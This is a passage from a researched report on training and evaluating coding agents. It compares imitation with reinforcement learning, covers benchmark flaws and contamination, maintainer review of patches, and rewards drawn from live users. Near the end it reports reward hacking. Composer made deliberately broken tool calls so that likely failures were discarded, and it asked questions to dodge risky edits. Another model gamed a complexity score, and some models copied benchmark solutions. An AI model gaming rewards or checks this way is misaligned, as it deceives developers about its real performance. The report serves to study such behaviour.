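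The gain of four questions could easily be chance, because the reinforced model solved five that the untrained model missed and missed one that the untrained model solved. Its lead over the imitator is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed one that the imitator solved. Imitation had made the agent repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 before training and 46 after reinforcement.

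Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward itself, since the questions were the same. But the imitator had only 200 example rollouts while the reinforced model made 16,000 attempts, which is an unequal comparison by Hou and colleagues' standard. Imitation also does not have to reduce variety. Mohsin and colleagues gave extra weight to rollouts that explored different parts of the code, and their imitator tried an average of 1.98 different places per issue in eight attempts, up from 1.41.

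### What each method makes a model forget

Training on one kind of task can damage other skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much damage reinforcement learning and imitation did when both reached the same performance on the new task. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested each version on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged, while imitation weakened them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

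The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers to the new tasks from its original answers. KL divergence measures this distance by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. Suppose the untrained model repairs the parcel function with `cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)` in 30% of attempts and with `cost = 2 * weight - 15` in 5%. Reinforcement learning rewards both repairs. If the trained model always writes one of the two and keeps their proportions, the divergence, averaged over its own outputs, is log₂(1/0.35), or 1.5 bits. If a developer instead trains the model to imitate only the rarer line, the test results are the same but the divergence is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits.

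Imitation can avoid the damage if the examples stay close to what the model would write anyway. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, it forgot as little as that model did. They also ran a small image-recognition experiment in which they could calculate the closest correct answers exactly. Imitating those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depends more on the source of the examples than on the training method.

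Those studies did not test coding agents, and the evidence for coding agents is mixed. In SWE-RL's comparison, imitation slightly weakened some of the skills tested. But *OpenSWE* reports that imitating coding rollouts improved results by up to 12 points on a mathematics test and at least 5 on science tests, without harming factual recall.

### Combining the two

Mohsin and colleagues made the most useful comparison for a gym builder. They trained one coding model in all four possible ways, using the same 230 issues for imitation and for reinforcement. The model imitated rollouts from its own attempts, which were guided by several search procedures, so no stronger teacher was involved. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

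| Training | 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks | SWE-PolyBench | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 20.4 | 2.3 |
| Imitation only | 35.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement only | 35.9 | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 43.0 | 31.8 | 20.2 |

On each of the three benchmarks, the two methods alone gave almost the same result, and combining them was clearly better than using either one. On the first two, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that imitation made the later practice more productive. On SWE-bench Pro it was smaller than the sum, perhaps because the untrained model often failed there for basic reasons that either method could correct. The comparison matches the model, issues and harness but not the amount of computing, since the combined version had both kinds of training.

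Imitation before reinforcement learning does not always help. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on its four models trained to imitate Claude, and none improved in 100 steps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites conflicting studies. Some found that imitation hinders later reinforcement learning. Another found that bugs in the training software explained the reported advantages of several more complicated methods. Once the bugs were fixed, imitation followed by reinforcement learning did best. The survey also cites evidence that stopping imitation early makes a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, even though more imitation would have raised its score before reinforcement learning began.

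What a model has learned from plain text also matters. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through the same brief imitation training and the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy could predict code beforehand, the more reward it earned afterwards.

Developers can also use the solve rates from screening the training tasks to decide which method to start with. If the model fails nearly every attempt, it is better to start by training it on a few thousand varied rollouts from a stronger model. Once the model uses its tools properly and succeeds some of the time, further imitation helps less, and the developer can switch to reinforcement. A model that already gets mixed results can go straight to reinforcement, as Mehta and colleagues' did. If the tests are unreliable or the budget is small, it makes sense to stay with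 imitation. A model that has been trained by reinforcement is also a good source of rollouts for training others.

| What the agent should learn | Imitation | Reinforcement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit format and basic routine | Well | Well, if some attempts earn a reward | Wei and colleagues: correct format rose from 12% to about 96% with either method |
| Skills that its own attempts never show | Well, if the teacher has them | Cannot teach directly | Yue and colleagues: only imitating a teacher added new solutions; Together AI: little progress where every attempt failed |
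| Skills that the teacher lacks | Badly | Well, if some attempts show them | Foster and colleagues: guarantees only up to the teacher's level; *ExecCritic*: large gain from reward after imitation slowed |
| Recovering from its own mistakes | Badly, unless the rollouts show it | Well | SWE-smith's student got stuck far more often than its teacher; RLEF's model learned to use test results |
| Solving familiar kinds of task more reliably | Fairly well | Fairly well alone, better after imitation | Mohsin and colleagues: similar gains alone, the largest together |
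| Keeping a variety of solutions | Depends on the variety of the examples | Disputed | Zhai and colleagues: imitation narrowed the agent's searches; Yue and colleagues: reinforcement lost rare solutions; Cursor: best-of-K rose |
| New tasks without losing old skills | Badly, if the examples are far from its own style | Well | Shenfeld and colleagues, on small models and not on coding agents |
| Good style and anything else the tests ignore | Well, if the examples have it | Cannot teach without a separate reward | Cursor: bad habits appeared during training and needed extra rewards |

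## Judging the trained agent

A rising reward shows that an agent is getting better at its training tasks, but the agent may only be learning the layout of a few projects or the gaps in their tests. In self-play, it can become good at repairing bugs it wrote itself while getting worse at repairing bugs that people wrote. To find out whether training improved the agent's programming more generally, the developer has to compare it with the untrained model on tasks that weren't used in training.

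### Five steps for testing a gain

1. Hold out whole repositories, so that familiarity with a project cannot raise the score.
2. Include kinds of work that the gym lacks. An agent trained on planted faults should also have to add features or use another programming language.
3. Run both models in the same harness, with the same limits on time, memory and context.
4. Repeat the test and, if the budget allows, the training.
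5. Compare the gain with its sampling error.

A different set-up can change a score more than a training run does. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that four AI companies published with their new models in the same week. On the AutomationBench benchmark, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and Meta listed it at 50.3%. Marie attributes such differences to the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. The companies also copied many of their rivals' scores from other announcements, so a carefully tuned new model may appear beside older results from a weaker set-up.

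A developer can check a set-up by reproducing a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, describes how it reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4. It also recorded its hardware, which can affect results. Even one organisation's scores may not be comparable over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026. It also runs only the 484 tasks that work on its machines.

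Repeating the test removes only some of the chance variation in a model's score. Suppose a model always solves 200 of 500 tasks, never solves another 200, and solves the remaining 100 half the time. Its score averages 50% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging four runs halves that standard deviation to 0.5 points. But the 500 tasks are a sample of all possible tasks, so even endless repeats would only reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.0. Repeating the test also can't show whether a second training run would have gone as well as the first.

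### RepoFactory's gains, step by step

*From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that a 35-billion-parameter student model improved on all five benchmarks after it was trained to imitate RepoFactory's whole-project rollouts. The developers had excluded repositories that appear in established coding benchmarks. The model may still have memorized some fixes during its original training, but that could also have raised its scores before the imitation training, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

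Four of the five benchmarks test work other than building whole projects. The harness was Claude Code 2.1.140, with the context limit and sampling settings fixed. A second harness would have shown whether the student improved at programming in general or only at using Claude Code.

The paper reports no repeated training runs, but it does report training models of three sizes. All three improved on NL2Repo-Bench, by 12.2 to 22.6 points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gains on that benchmark.

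In the last step, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8% to 72.2%. The standard errors of the two scores are √(0.658 × 0.342 / 500), or 2.1 points, and √(0.722 × 0.278 / 500), or 2.0 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the 6.4-point gain is √(2.1² + 2.0²), or 2.9 points, so the gain is about 2.2 times its standard error.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
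|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 22.6 | Under 7, if it has at least 100 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.3 | About 2.2, even with 1,000 tasks |

The student clearly became better at building projects and probably better at repairs. The gain on Terminal-Bench could easily be chance, even though it looks larger than the gain on SWE-bench Verified, because the student solved only six more of the 89 tasks (36 instead of 30). The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is too small to count as evidence of improvement.

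A task-by-task comparison would settle more. If b tasks pass only after training and c only before it, the gain on n tasks is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The student solved 32 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified after training than before. If it solved 60 tasks it had previously failed and failed 28 it had previously solved, comparing the runs task by task gives a standard error of 1.9 points, instead of the 2.9 points from treating the runs as independent. The gain is then about 3.5 times the standard error. Developers can do this calculation without more testing if they keep every task's result from both runs.

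### Why older benchmarks no longer separate strong models

SWE-bench Verified can still measure improvement in a student that solves two thirds of the tasks, but the strongest models have almost no room left to improve on it. In *From Repositories to Training Environments*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 96.0%, a difference of one task. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

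Some of the remaining failures are the benchmark's fault. Epoch AI once estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks had serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, found more. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

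- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One project's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task statement never mentions, so many correct solutions crash.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task statement left out. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

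These 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Still, OpenAI considered 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, extremely difficult or impossible to pass, and those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%. To reach 96.2%, a model must pass at least 63 of the 82. It might do this by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require.

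OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized some of the benchmark's tasks by having GPT-5 question three other models about them for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and solution when given only the task's identifier. Every model tested had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

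OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter then flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the version history.

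Broken tasks can also make a benchmark too easy. For 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, the flaw that human engineers chose most often was tests that accept incomplete solutions. A developer using either benchmark should therefore remove the tasks known to be broken and compare both models on the rest.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Even a perfect set of tests would measure only what the program does. This repair of the parcel function returns the right price for every weight, with or without express delivery:

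```python
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10 and express:
        return 2 * (5 + 2 * (weight - 10))
    if weight > 10:
        return 5 + 2 * (weight - 10)
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

The basic price now appears in three places. If it rises to 6 euros, a programmer who changes only the first line will leave heavy parcels at the old price. The verifier gives this version full reward because nobody has to extend the code during the exercise.

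Tests can miss security flaws because they mostly use the inputs that ordinary customers enter. Python has a value called NaN, for "not a number", which is neither larger nor smaller than any number, so the original parcel function neither rejects it nor adds a surcharge, and charges 5 euros. If an online form passes a customer's text straight to Python's number converter, anyone who types "nan" as the weight can ship a parcel of any weight for that price. A builder who gets the expected prices by running the original program might record 5 euros as correct for NaN, and an agent whose code sensibly raised an error would then fail the test.

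Tests also don't measure how much else the agent changed. An agent that corrects a wrong sign and reformats the whole file earns the same reward as one that changes only the sign, but a colleague has to read all of the first agent's edits.

Most gyms also have no customer to ask. If a request for parcel insurance doesn't mention a minimum premium, a good programmer might ask whether there is one, but the agent has to guess or find the answer in the code. The agent never practises deciding whether to offer insurance either, because the original developers already made that choice.

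### Would a maintainer accept the change?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much of this matters to project maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

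METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the tests accepted about 58% of the attempts and the maintainers about 23%. The adjusted gap depends on the human baseline, which is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, still substantial even at the low end.

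The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one try, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. A developer should try such instructions before training a model on quality. Other parts of the study favored the agents, because METR removed their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to require new tests. The maintainers' scores seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was only 4.1 points,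 well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

### FrontierCode and the current scores

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, turned this kind of review into a benchmark. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A rubric, or written list of criteria, covers the code's correctness, the quality of its tests, its style, and whether the agent changed only what it should.

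Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero, and the others have weights. For the insurance option, calculating the right premium might be a blocking criterion. Reusing the program's existing code for reading options might be worth 2 points, adding useful tests another 2, and leaving unrelated files alone 1. A solution that rewrote unrelated files but met every other criterion would score 4 out of 5.

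Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has more blocking criteria and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should work out without being told. If a request mentions a wrong surcharge in `shipping_cost` and the same mistake exists in the function for returned parcels, a thorough agent fixes both.

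Human-written code does not always meet these standards. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted. One auditing agent found a security hole in an accepted change, and Cognition reported the hole to the project.

The new version separates models much better. The eight models Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, so the models that did well on the easier tasks were not always the most thorough. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison.

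That is 3.6 points above Cognition's best result from October. The main part of version 1.1 has 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. With that many tasks, a score near 50% can have a standard error of up to 5 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

Private code gives another check, because no model can have learned the solutions from the internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' production systems, such as billing and tax calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. This figure is rough because there were only ten tasks, even though each was attempted eight times.

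The table gives leading published scores as of 5 December 2026.

| Benchmark | Score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol | *From Repositories to Training Environments* |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% | Not named | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cognition |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Specific Labs |

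METR's maintainers and FrontierCode both assess one change at a time. Their assessments can identify code that looks hard to extend, but that is only indirect evidence of what happens when someone extends it. A more direct test would be to have an agent build a program, give it a series of new requirements, and measure whether each later change takes more work or breaks more of the earlier features. The parcel repair with three copies of the basic price would pass the first round but might fail a second that raised the price.

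### Rewarding quality as well as correctness

A developer can use a rubric in training as well as in evaluation. Tests decide whether an attempt earns anything, and a reviewing model then scores its quality from 0 to 1. One possible reward is

reward = pass × (0.5 + 0.5 × quality)

where pass is 1 or 0. A correct solution always earns at least 0.5, so good style can never make up for a wrong price. This also makes easy tasks useful again. If all eight attempts at the parcel repair pass, an ordinary reward teaches GRPO nothing. With quality scores between 0.2 and 0.9, the rewards range from 0.60 to 0.95, and the model learns to prefer the cleaner repairs.

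Good rubrics take a lot of work. At FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, 1,000 tasks would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's working time. A large gym would therefore need general criteria or model-written rubrics. Accuracy also appears to be limited, since maintainers in METR's human baseline rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. As with errors in tests, random disagreement tends to average out, but the model will learn any consistent reviewer bias.

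The model can also learn to score well on a measure of code quality without writing better code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

Published results for this approach are less complete than those for test-based rewards. Cursor designed its rewards for style and communication to correct particular bad habits. The Qwen team's monitor clearly changed how agents worked, but it checked for cheating, not readability.

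### Learning from live users

Cursor has also trained Composer on its users' reactions. Its gyms imitate a programmer's computer quite well, but Jackson and colleagues, who work at Cursor, found it much harder to imitate the programmer. They therefore put a version of the model into the product, collect billions of tokens of interaction, and turn users' responses into rewards. After updating the model, they run their usual tests to check that it hasn't got worse, then release it. One cycle takes about five hours, so each round of training uses reactions to a nearly current version of the model.

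In an experiment that divided users between versions of Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. It reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. These improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error, although with so many users they can measure small changes precisely.

An edit that stays in the code is also an imperfect sign of quality. The user may not have noticed the problem, and most feedback arrives within an hour, long before anyone has to extend the code. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages. Users would then judge finished work, which would give less frequent but clearer feedback.

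Composer found two new ways to avoid bad rewards. In one, it learned to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, because Cursor at first discarded any example that contained a broken call. If an accepted edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1, an attempt with a 10% chance of acceptance earns −0.8 on average, which is worse than having the attempt discarded. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures. Golubev and colleagues had found a similar problem with discarding attempts that ran out of context.

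Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of interactions that included edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Asking questions is one of the skills that tests leave out, but this reward taught it for the wrong reason. If a question earns 0, an agent with the rewards above does best to ask whenever its work has less than a 50% chance of being accepted. It would ask about a clear request that is hard to program, and guess at an ambiguous one when the most likely reading has a 60% chance of being right. A better reward would also count the user's time and the quality of the final result.

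Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide with live users than in a simulated gym, because people notice when they don't get what they need. They add that a reward that captures what users want can only lead to a better model. But both of these problems arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted, and the company's monitoring revealed the second one.

### Could richer gyms teach the missing skills?

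Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, argue in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that reinforcement learning could do so. As in their essay on replication training, they attribute models' narrow skills to a lack of variety in the gyms, not to the training method. They compare training in a typical gym to learning software engineering without the internet, with standard tools that lack some features, and with at most two colleagues. They propose training a model first on examples from human professionals, so that it succeeds often enough to earn some reward, and then in richer and more varied gyms. Eventually, they suggest, models could learn directly from their successes and failures at work.

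Erdil and colleagues also identify grading as the main obstacle. Checking whether a change passes a thorough set of tests is easy, but grading is much harder when a customer doesn't know exactly what they want, when the question is whether code will be easy to maintain, or when an early design decision will be hard to reverse. They conclude that without a way to grade these things, nobody can tell whether an agent could work as an independent engineer.

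Later results support the claim about variety. CodeMidas and RepoFactory showed that practice at rebuilding features or whole projects improved other kinds of programming. But their benchmarks also scored the agents by running code, so the results don't show that the agents learned to write maintainable programs or ask good questions.

Working programs could supply some of the missing grading. A builder could train an agent to ask questions by leaving the minimum premium out of the insurance request and having another model, with access to the original program, play the customer. The hidden tests would check whether the agent's program applies the minimum, and a small penalty for each question would discourage unnecessary questions. The simulated customer would still differ from real ones, which is why Cursor turned to live users.

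To train for maintainability, the builder could have the agent add features in the order a real project gained them. The agent would write the parcel function, then add insurance, then change the basic price, and part of the reward would depend on the later steps. These attempts would take more compute, and it would be harder to trace a late failure to an early decision. This sequence also wouldn't teach the agent which features are worth building, because the project's history contains only the choices its developers made.
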